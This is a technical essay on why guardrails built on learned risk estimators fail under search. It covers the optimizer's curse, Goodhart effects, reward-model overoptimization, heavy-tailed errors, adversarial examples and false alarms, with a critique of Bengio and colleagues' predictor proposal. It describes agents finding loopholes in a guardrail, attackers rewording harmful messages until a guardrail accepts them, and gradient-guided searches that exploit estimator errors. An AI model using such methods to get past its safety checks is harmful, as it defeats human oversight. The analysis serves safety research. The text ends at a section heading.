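The errors do not affect which candidate is truly best, so $\varepsilon_j$ averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors ever change which candidate wins. The argument works for error distributions of any shape, and the errors need not be independent.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Anyone who takes these estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed. In the paper's example, quoted in an EA Forum entry, three options are all worth zero. If their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 30 options the expected disappointment is about 2, according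 to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the estimates were log scores in nats, the winner's raw score would be too high by a factor of about 2.3 with three candidates and 7.4 with thirty.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Because of a mistake in its simulation, the paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 when the true values were one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises this to 0.54, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07.

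### How much of the winner's lead is error?

With normal distributions there is an exact answer. Suppose the candidates' true scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, and the errors are independent of them with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Then a candidate with estimated score $\hat s$ has an expected true score of

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \hat s] \;=\; \mu + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(\hat s - \mu).$$

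If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is error. The table gives the expected lead when both standard deviations are 1 nat and the search picks the best of $n$ independent candidates. The number of candidates is a simple measure of *optimization pressure*, or how strongly a search favours high scores.

| Candidates | Estimated lead (nats) | True lead (nats) | Error (nats) | Error as a factor |
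|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 3 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 15 |

In this model, the true lead grows along with the error, so a longer search finds better candidates but also overstates their scores more.

Error's share of the winner's lead depends on how widely the true scores vary. Most hypotheses about the world have negligible posterior weight, so true log scores could easily have a standard deviation of 100 nats. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat would then account for only 0.01% of the lead. This is a reasonable argument that designers need not worry about small, well-behaved errors. It fails if the errors are occasionally enormous, as they can be for hypotheses with tiny true weights.

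Another argument in the estimator's favour is that the optimizer's curse can be corrected. Smith and Winkler do this by combining each estimate with a prior in the Bayesian way. The formula above does so for the normal case by pulling high estimates towards the mean. Choosing the highest corrected estimate no longer leads to disappointment on average. Similarly, if it rains on 90% of the days to which a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance, that remains true when someone picks out the day with her highest forecast. Training a network to predict outcomes pushes it towards the same property, so the optimizer's curse does not apply to every learned estimator.

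But the property has to hold among the highest estimates, where a developer can hardly test it. A search over 10,000 candidates typically returns one from the top 0.01% of estimates. A calibration test with 5,000 cases, the minimum that Hermans and colleagues used for each problem, contains an average of 0.5 cases from that range, so the estimator could pass the test and still be badly wrong about nearly everything the search returns.

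### How rare errors become common

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all candidates are so badly overrated that they outrank everything else. If the search compares $n$ independent candidates, it returns an overrated one unless it happens to draw none of them, so the probability is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, a single random candidate has a 0.01% chance of being overrated. The best of 1,000 has a chance of about 10%, the best of 10,000 about 63%, and the best of 100,000 more than 99.99%. The network is equally accurate in all four cases. But if the errors raise the overrated candidates' harm probabilities from 0 to 1, the average over all candidates rises by only 0.0001, however many candidates the guardrail examines.

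Random testing is an inefficient way to rule out such errors. To keep the probability of finding one in a search over 10,000 candidates below 1%, $p$ must be below about one in a million. A developer who wanted 95% confidence in that figure would need to check about three million random hypotheses against known right answers without finding a bad error.

The formula assumes independent candidates, but a real search would probably produce many near-copies. If 10,000 proposals are mostly rewordings of 100 ideas, and rewording doesn't affect the error, then $n$ is closer to 100. But a trained generator proposes more of whatever scored well before. If some of those hypotheses were overrated, its later proposals will contain more overrated ones than $p$ suggests. A search that follows the estimator's gradients could reach overrated hypotheses with far fewer candidates.

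### Does the 2026 accuracy claim cover a search?

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that their estimator becomes accurate with enough training. They write $Q_t(y \mid x)$ for its estimate, after $t$ steps of training, of the probability of statement $y$ given context $x$. The exact posterior, given $n$ records, is $P_n(y \mid x)$. Their central assumption concerns $\lambda_n$, the distribution of queries that the system meets in use. It holds that there is a tolerance $\delta_t$, shrinking to zero, such that

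$$\lambda_n\bigl(\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\}\bigr) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

In words, the share of queries with a noticeable error tends to zero.

From this they prove a property they call epistemic caution, which limits unjustified confidence. With their parameter set to 0.1, a failure is a query where the estimate is above 0.95 but the exact posterior is below 0.90, or where the estimate is below 0.05 but the posterior is above 0.10. Every failure therefore involves an error of more than 0.05. Once the tolerance falls below 0.05, the assumption covers all these failures, so their share of queries tends to zero.

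The proof is sound, but a shrinking share of errors may not help much when a search chooses the queries. Suppose that at stage $t$ of training, an estimator is exactly right except on a fraction $1/t$ of queries, where it gives the highest possible score. The assumption holds for randomly chosen queries, because $1/t$ tends to zero, but a search through all queries still returns an error at every stage.

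A limited search is less likely to return an error. If it draws $n$ candidates from a fixed distribution, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of queries have errors, the winner has an error with probability at most $n\epsilon$, because the winner is one of the candidates. With the imaginary estimator at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, a search over 1,000 candidates returns an error at most 0.1% of the time, and a search over a million returns one about 63% of the time. The accuracy claim therefore carries over to a search whose size stays fixed while training continues, but not to one that grows as fast as the errors become rarer.

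The queries that a search returns depend on the estimator's current errors, so their distribution changes during training. Bengio and colleagues define $\lambda_n$ as the distribution that results from how the system selects queries in use, which could be read as including any search, but $\lambda_n$ depends on the data and not on $t$, so it cannot represent this change. Making $\lambda_n$ depend on $t$ would be easy, and the proof of epistemic caution would still work. But the assumption would then be that the network becomes accurate where the search looks for high scores, which is the point in dispute.

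A later step in the paper uses a stronger form of convergence, in which the error on each query tends to zero as training resources grow. If the number of possible queries is finite, the largest error also tends to zero, so in the limit of unlimited training a search can no longer find a large one. For finite training, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested, and they suggest that safety-critical uses may need a margin for error. But they base the margin on an error bound that holds only for most queries, so it can fail when a search picks the exceptions.

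Keeping the error small on every query would still not be enough for the product rule, because the convergence is in absolute differences between probabilities and the product rule compares ratios. If a hypothesis has a true weight of $10^{-30}$ and the network estimates $10^{-5}$, the absolute error is only 0.00001, but the log weight is wrong by about 58 nats. When the hypotheses are complete accounts of the world, their weights may all be this small, and the network could rank them in completely the wrong order even if its absolute errors were all very small.

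The paper's own guardrail does not search for a pessimistic hypothesis, so none of this refutes the paper. But a designer who adds such a search cannot assume that the paper's accuracy claim still holds.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The effect is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can make a measure diverge from the goal it stands for.

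*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no choice of measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian methods can correct for it. These claims are compatible because the correction removes the bias in the winner's score but does not reveal which candidate is best.

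*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection picks cases from a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A simplified model may fit ordinary cases but fail in extreme ones, or the world itself may behave differently in extreme cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. For the guardrail, the equivalent is a hypothesis unlike any in the training data. The correction for regressional Goodhart doesn't help much, because it relies on error sizes measured in ordinary cases.

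In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that the windmills slow the wind. Searching through hypotheses does not change the world in this way, but blocking actions might, because developers would later retrain the guardrail on records that contain few examples of actions that looked dangerous.

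*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals, such as an AI system that learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Such an agent would exploit errors in the same networks, separately from the guardrail's own search.

### Experiments with reward models

The best measurements of these effects come from *reward models*, networks that developers train on human judgements to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use the scores to select or train for better answers. This closely parallels the guardrail, because in both cases a search maximises a learned score that only approximates the real target. But the experiments are an analogy, because their candidates are answers to prompts rather than hypotheses about the world.

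In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Then they generated many answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest proxy score, and looked up its gold score.

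They measured optimization pressure by the relative entropy between the selected answers and the original ones. For the best of $n$ answers this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and then falls. They chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000. When they used reinforcement learning in place of selection, the gold score again rose and fell, with $\log d$ replacing the second $d$ in the formula.

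The decline can be very slow. According to the formula, the gain disappears when $d$ reaches twice its value at the peak, or four times the relative entropy. If the peak came at 100 answers, the gain would not disappear until about five million, assuming the formula held that far. $\beta$ was smaller with larger proxies, so the gold score fell less steeply.

Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot explain the decline, because in that model a higher estimate always means a higher expected true score. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. Their data are stronger evidence for the decline than for its cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula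 for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

The 2022 experiments did not give a clean rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a search uses $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. If the search may depart from the original distribution by a relative entropy of at most $K$, the expected gain in true reward is at most

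$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}},$$

where $q$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. So more search helps only until $K$ reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that point, doubling the maximum gain would require raising the amount of data to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the search picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57% for $M$. The experiment therefore can't really distinguish the two logarithmic rules for this proxy. For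 the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an idealised proxy that gives each answer its exact Bayesian expected reward. The expected true reward of any answer a search selects with this proxy equals the proxy's estimate. More search eventually stops raising the expected true reward, but it never lowers it. A decline like the one in the 2022 experiments therefore requires a proxy that departs from the exact Bayesian estimate, as every trained network does to some extent.

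If the same logic applies to a guardrail, the amount of search an estimator can support grows very slowly with its training data. This would especially affect harm estimators, which have few examples of serious harm to train on. But nobody has established that hypotheses about the world behave like independent normal draws, so we should not assume the exact formula applies to guardrails.

### When the errors have heavy tails

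With normal errors, a longer search keeps finding candidates with higher true scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Very large values are still rare under such a distribution, but much less so than under a normal one.

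Suppose true scores and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, and a candidate has an estimated score of 10. The most likely explanation is a true score of 5 and an error of 5. This is about $7 \times 10^{10}$ times as likely as a true score of 10 with no error, because a normal distribution makes one value of 10 much rarer than two values of 5.

Suppose instead that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x$ above 1. (These errors are all positive, but adding a constant to every score would not change the ranking.) The error exceeds 10 with probability one in a thousand, while the true score exceeds 10 with probability about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. Almost every candidate with an estimated score of 10 has that score because of the error.

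Among candidates with estimated scores of at least 3, the average true score is about 1.3. It falls to about 0.3 for a threshold of 10 and about 0.03 for a threshold of 100. The average true score of all candidates is zero, so a search with a very high threshold does almost no better than picking at random. With normal errors, the average true score would be about 5 for a threshold of 10 and about 50 for a threshold of 100.

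Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general. If the error is heavy-tailed in a somewhat stronger sense, and the true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound. Both results assume that errors and true values are independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true values, a higher estimate goes with a lower true value among the top candidates.

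Kwa and colleagues show that limiting a search's relative entropy from an ordinary distribution of candidates does not guarantee that it will avoid exploiting the estimator's errors. In the example above, an error beyond 10,000 has a probability of $10^{-12}$. A search that returned such candidates one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaved normally, would raise the average estimated score by more than 10. Its relative entropy from the original distribution would be about 0.02 nats, a tenth of that produced by picking the better of two random candidates. Simple best-of-$n$ selection doesn't exploit errors with so little relative entropy, but a trained generator might.

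These limits do not apply literally to the guardrail's score. Weights and harm probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their logarithms cannot exceed zero, and no error can be infinitely large. But the true scores have the same ceiling, so an absurd hypothesis can still outrank a real hazard. A guardrail's errors probably also depend on the true scores, since the least plausible hypotheses leave the most room for overestimation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formal account that does not assume independence. Kwa and colleagues warn that assumptions that seem sufficient to replace independence often are not.

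The evidence on real networks is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because these are distributions of scores rather than errors, they only suggest that the errors also have light tails. The samples were also small compared with a serious search. If one candidate in a million were grossly overrated, a sample of 30,000 would contain none of them 97% of the time, while a search through a million would find at least one 63% of the time.

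## Are the errors that a search finds adversarial examples?

The calculations so far describe a search that draws candidates at random and keeps the best one. A search can also use the network as a guide, by working out which changes to a candidate would raise its score and then making them. Researchers have used this method for more than a decade to construct *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes chosen to alter a network's output as much as possible. If $f(x)$ is the output for input $x$, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, the usual definition is

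$$\tilde x = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \Delta\bigl(f(x'),\, f(x)\bigr).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the new input so close to the original that the right answer should hardly change. A large change in the output is then evidence of a mistake. The guardrail's search also looks for the input with the most extreme output, but it doesn't have to stay near a hypothesis whose correct score is known. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the hypothesis is an adversarial example or a real hazard.

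### How small changes add up

The best-known explanation of adversarial examples, from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, uses a linear model. The numbers below are an invented illustration. Suppose an estimator describes a hypothesis by $d$ numbers and computes its log score as

$$s(x) = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_dx_d.$$

If each number may change by at most $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every number moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it. The log of the score then rises by $\epsilon(|a_1| + \dots + |a_d|)$. With 10,000 numbers, coefficients of size 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, each change adds only 0.0005 nats, but together they add 5 nats, which multiplies the score by about 150.

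If the numbers move in random directions instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.05 nats. The best of a million random attempts would raise it by about 0.24 nats, and a rise of 1 nat would take more than $10^{88}$ attempts. But the gradient of the score gives the direction that raises it for each of the 10,000 numbers, and computing it takes about as much work as a few evaluations of the network.

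A developer who tested this estimator on random variations would therefore find almost nothing wrong with it. The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ from the previous section doesn't apply to a search that follows the gradient, so the tiny $p$ here shouldn't reassure the developer. Real networks aren't linear, so such a search takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

Words can't change by 0.05, so a hypothesis in ordinary language is harder to attack in this way. However, a search can do well without gradients by changing one wording at a time. Suppose a hypothesis has 100 details, each with two wordings that mean the same thing. For each detail, the estimator scores one wording 0.05 nats above their average and the other 0.05 nats below. The best of 1,000 random combinations would score about 1.6 nats too high. A search that switches each wording in turn, and keeps the switch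 if the score rises, needs only 101 evaluations to reach the maximum error of 5 nats.

This example assumes that the effects of the wordings are additive. If they interact, the search may get stuck before it reaches the maximum. A generator trained to propose high-scoring hypotheses could also learn which wordings raise the estimator's scores, even without receiving the estimator's gradient.

### Does it help to require plausibility?

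One defence is to restrict the search to plausible hypotheses. For images, this would exclude the many adversarial changes that look like faint noise no camera would produce.

In the linear model, suppose that only $k$ of the $d$ independent directions of change lead to plausible hypotheses, and that these directions have no special relationship to the estimator's errors. Restricting a step of fixed length to these directions then multiplies the largest possible gain by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 10 plausible directions out of 1,000, a gain of 5 nats becomes 0.5 nats. The search can still find whatever errors lie in the plausible directions.

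The guardrail also has to learn which directions are plausible. Suppose the search may raise the estimated harm only by steps that leave the estimated plausibility unchanged. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two estimators' gradients, this condition multiplies the gain from a small step by

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

For two unrelated gradients in 1,000 dimensions, $c^2$ averages 0.001, so the search loses about 0.05% of its gain. Holding one estimated score constant rules out only one direction, compared with the 990 that perfect knowledge of plausibility would have ruled out.

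That comparison is too pessimistic about a good plausibility estimator. Over longer steps in an implausible direction, the estimator's score would fall and the search would have to turn back. This defence fails in directions where the estimator has not learned to lower its score. The image networks gave house numbers higher densities than familiar photographs, which suggests that such failures can be large, although researchers disagree about whether those densities were wrong.

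Under the product rule, the search maximises the sum of the two log scores instead of treating plausibility as a separate condition. It can therefore gain as much by exploiting errors in the plausibility estimator as by exploiting errors in the harm estimator. If the two gradients are equally steep and orthogonal, a small step can raise the sum by $\sqrt2$ times as much as it could raise either log score alone. The factor is 2 if one network computes both scores and the equally steep gradients point the same way.

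### Attacks on amortized posteriors

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, tested whether small changes to the data can fool networks that do amortized inference. Their attack looked for a small change $\delta$ to the data $x$ that made the estimated posterior as different as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid x+\delta)\bigr).$$

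Here $\theta$ stands for the simulator's unknown parameters, $q$ is the network's estimate of their posterior, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is relative entropy. The attack repeatedly stepped along the gradient and shrank the total change whenever it exceeded the limit.

The six tasks included predator and prey populations, two models of an epidemic, and the voltage of a nerve cell. Gloeckler and colleagues trained each network on 100,000 simulations. For comparison, they also added random changes to the same data, of the same size as the attack's changes. The attack changed the posterior more than the random changes did on every task and at every size they tried. The difference was several orders of magnitude on every task except a linear model with normally distributed noise.

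Even a correct posterior should change a little when the data change, so they also checked whether the new estimates were wrong. They drew parameters from the estimated posterior and ran the simulator with them. If the estimate were right, the simulated data should have resembled the altered data. In the cases they illustrated, the simulated data matched neither the altered data nor the original. For the nerve cell, the original recording had a single spike, but the simulations based on the altered recording produced two.

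The stronger attacks also made the networks assign high probability to the wrong parameters, so their credible regions often excluded the true ones. In a guardrail, the same failure could leave the true hypothesis out of the credible set.

Gloeckler and colleagues considered whether the attack creates data that the simulator could never have produced or exploits the particular network. They found signs of the first in one of the epidemic models, where the altered data showed infections rising again after they had almost disappeared. A check for plausible data might catch that. But the attacks differed greatly between networks trained for the same task, which suggests that each attack mostly exploited the quirks of its own network.

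These results may overstate the risk for typical problems, because the tasks were chosen to have unusually many data dimensions, which might leave more room for an attack. The attack also changed the data and kept the true parameters fixed, whereas the guardrail's search keeps the data fixed and changes the hypothesis. The attack is therefore most like someone tampering with the guardrail's records. Similar attacks on hypotheses seem possible, because LawZero's estimator would take the hypothesis as part of its input, but the experiment did not test them.

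To defend against the attack, Gloeckler and colleagues added a penalty during training. For a small change $\delta$, the relative entropy is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} I_x\,\delta,$$

where $I_x$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how quickly the estimated posterior changes as the data change in each direction. If its largest eigenvalue is 200, a change of length 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the posterior by about 1 nat. The penalty is the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is at least as large as the biggest one and much cheaper to estimate. Training with it does not require a new attack on every example at every step, as a common earlier defence does.

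The penalty made the networks more robust, but it also biased their posteriors, and more training data would not remove this bias. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) reports a similar drawback for a defence that alters the training data, where more robust estimators used good data less efficiently. The paper also compared a network with exact Bayesian calculation on the simple problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The two were about equally sensitive to bad data, so some of this sensitivity comes from the assumed model and would remain with a perfect network.

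A network that keeps a probability distribution over its parameters can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that guarantees exist for the exact version of such networks under idealised conditions. But exact calculation is generally infeasible, and earlier researchers had easily fooled the approximate versions.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

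In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, their term for the estimator. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. They have in mind harms that would require the guardrail to misjudge many steps of the same plan, such as an AI system escaping human oversight.

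Their theorem groups possible predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Let $C$ be a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C\,R.$$

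Within each band, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most $CR$. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the overall probability would be at most one in a million.

The argument for a small $R$ is that coordinated errors are rare. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, sending 100 critical messages to each. For this to happen, the chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors in a band would misjudge any given message, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would misjudge them all is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They use the 1% and the independence only as an illustration.

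An appendix replaces independence with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each possible query, and supposes that the harm depends on $m$ of them. If all directions are equally likely, those $m$ dimensions contain on average a share $m/d$ of the total squared error. The probability that they contain a share of at least $v$, for any $v$ above this average, is at most

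$$\exp\!\left[-\tfrac d2\left(v\log\tfrac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\log\tfrac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, the average share is 1%, and the probability of a share above 5% is less than $10^{-89}$.

Errors in a real network would not be equally likely in every direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can collapse if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the training loss. They therefore require training to give safety questions at least a minimum weight.

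The argument for a small $C$ is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that it rewards, but nothing would steer it towards them. This is a reasonable argument against a network developing a hidden plan. But in practice nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous predictors with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that $R$ is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

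The theorem concerns which predictor training produces, while a search looks for the queries on which that predictor is wrong. In the chatbot example, if the predictor misjudges a random 1% of messages, it has a 1% chance of misjudging any one message chosen in advance, but a search through 1,000 messages has a 99.996% chance of finding at least one that it misjudges.

Now suppose an attacker can rewrite each of the 10,000 harmful messages up to 1,000 times, until the guardrail accepts it. If every version is equally harmful and the errors are independent, the attacker has about a 65% chance of getting all 10,000 messages through. The network's errors are no more coordinated than before, but the attacker can search for one on each message. Real errors would be correlated, so neither 65% nor $10^{-20{,}000}$ is a realistic estimate, but the comparison shows that the rarity argument holds only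 if nobody uses the network's answers to choose queries.

A developer could count the search as part of the system and apply the theorem again. The inequality would still hold, but the argument that $R$ is small would fail, since scattered errors could now be enough. The theorem also doesn't cover false alarms. A guardrail that blocks everything adds no harm under the paper's definition, even if most of its reasons for blocking are wrong.

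Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees. They expect partial robustness to such queries, mainly because their system records untrusted text as something that a source said, so it treats an instruction hidden in a document as evidence about the document rather than as a command. This should help against attacks through documents, but it would protect the guardrail's own search less, because that search proposes hypotheses as possible facts about the world rather than as claims by a source.

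### Where the comparison breaks down

Adversarial examples usually involve someone trying to fool a network. The guardrail's search can find overestimates without an attacker, because it selects hypotheses with high scores.

Without an attacker, the developer has the advantage of controlling the search, and can limit its size, withhold the estimator's gradients or stop it early. An attacker, such as an agent that has learned to find loopholes in the guardrail, would not keep to these limits.

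Hypotheses also differ from images in ways that could make errors easier to detect. Changing one pixel slightly almost never changes what a picture shows, but adding the word "not" to a hypothesis can reverse its meaning. A large change in the estimate may then be correct, so similar wording doesn't mean that two hypotheses should get similar scores. Paraphrases are a better test, because two statements with the same meaning should have the same probability. Logical relations between statements allow another test. For example, if one statement implies another, it cannot be more probable than the other.

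Bengio and colleagues recommend testing their estimator with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and implications. These tests could expose the wording errors in the earlier example, where equivalent versions of a hypothesis differed by up to 10 nats. They would miss an error that affects every version equally, such as one about how a particular chemical behaves. A search could still find that error, and the hypothesis it returned would be clearly written and consistent.

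## How does the search produce false alarms?

Suppose an AI system that runs a household proposes to start the dishwasher at midnight, and the harm to avoid is a fire or a flood. The dishwasher has run 500 times without trouble, but yesterday there was a small puddle beside it. The most worrying realistic explanation is a loose drain hose, which has a posterior weight of 0.2 and would cause a flood with probability 0.3. If the estimates were exact, the product rule would select this hypothesis, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would let the dishwasher run.

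Estimation errors can push a different hypothesis to the top. The plausibility estimator may overrate the weight of an implausible one, the harm estimator may overrate the harm of a harmless one, or both may err on the same one. The table gives an invented example of each. (Each description is shorthand for a complete account of the house that includes it.)

| Hypothesis | True weight | Estimated weight | True harm | Estimated harm | Estimated product |
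|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drain hose is loose | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| An intruder rewired the machine this afternoon | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.067 |
| The door seal is worn and lets out a few drops | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| The inlet valve is stuck, but the overflow switch works | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Any one of the last three errors is enough to make the guardrail block the dishwasher. The harm estimate for the intruder is correct, since a machine rewired in that way probably would catch fire, but the weight is too high, perhaps because the story is detailed and coherent. The worn seal is quite likely and explains the puddle, but the harm estimator may have learned to associate any leak near an electrical appliance with danger.

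The stuck valve outranks the hose only because of both errors together. The weight error alone would give a product of 0.001 and the harm error alone 0.008, both well below the hose's 0.06. The two errors could easily have a common cause. People write about dishwashers that flood kitchens but seldom about overflow switches that worked, so a network trained on such text might overestimate both the weight and the harm of a stuck valve.

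If the threshold had been below 0.3, the guardrail would have blocked the dishwasher anyway because of the hose, and the errors would have changed only the stated reason for the block.

### A million odd hypotheses

An error large enough to make the intruder story competitive must be very rare, but a search can choose from a great many such stories. In Bengio's 2024 essay, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior. Suppose a hypothesis is identical to a harmless account of the house until this afternoon, then adds an intruder or a sudden fault, which takes 29 more bits to describe. It fits all the past data equally well, so its weight stays at $2^{-29}$ of the harmless account's, or about $e^{-20}$. There are over 500 million ways to fill 29 bits, so a million of them could plausibly describe a fire tonight.

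Suppose each of these million hypotheses has a weight of $e^{-20}$ and a harm probability close to 1. Together they hold about 0.2% of the posterior. Each has a log score of $-20$, while the hose's is $\log(0.2 \times 0.3) = -2.8$, so the hose scores 17.2 nats higher.

Now add an independent, normally distributed error to each odd hypothesis's log weight, with mean zero and a standard deviation of $s$ nats. For simplicity, assume the estimates for the hose are exact. The largest of a million such errors averages $4.86s$, so the best odd hypothesis scores about

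$$-20 + 4.86\,s,$$

and it overtakes the hose once $s$ exceeds about 3.5. If the search examines only 1,000 of the odd hypotheses, the largest error averages $3.24s$ and the limit rises to about 5.3. A stronger search therefore tolerates less error. The table gives the probability that an odd hypothesis wins.

| Error $s$ (nats) | Search examines 1,000 | Search examines 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
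| 3.5 | 0.05% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 99.98% |
| 5 | 25% | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 88% | over 99.99% |

With a million candidates, false alarms go from rare to nearly certain as $s$ rises from 3 to 4, so a developer who slightly underestimates $s$ could wrongly expect them to be rare.

A standard deviation of 3.5 nats corresponds to a factor of about 33. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect errors even this large in weights near $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

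Errors that the odd hypotheses share are less dangerous here, because a search exploits only differences between candidates. If the whole group shares half of the error variance at $s = 4$, the probability of a false alarm falls from 99.98% to about 12%. But when the shared error is large, it raises the estimates for thousands of odd hypotheses at once.

In this example, smaller errors are enough to cause a false alarm under the credible-set rule. An odd hypothesis only needs an estimated weight of about $\alpha$ to enter the set, even if it scores below the hose, and its high harm then determines the result. This happens once $s$ exceeds about 3.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.01, or about 2.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.0001. If $\alpha$ is below $2 \times 10^{-9}$, the odd hypotheses can enter without any error.

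### Fewer candidates, smaller errors

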